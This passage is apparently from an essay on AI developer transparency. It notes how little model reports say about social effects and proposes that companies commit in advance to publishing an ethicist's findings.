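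Companies decide whether outsiders see such records, and they publish little of this kind even about finished models. Researchers examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and found that coverage of social effects was sparse and often superficial, and had declined in some areas, including bias. Anthropic published the disappointing honeypot results along with the better ones, but a company has little reason to announce that its ethicist changed nothing, or that she was right and her manager overruled her. Before she starts, the company could commit to publishing the results and name the behaviour it expects her work to change.
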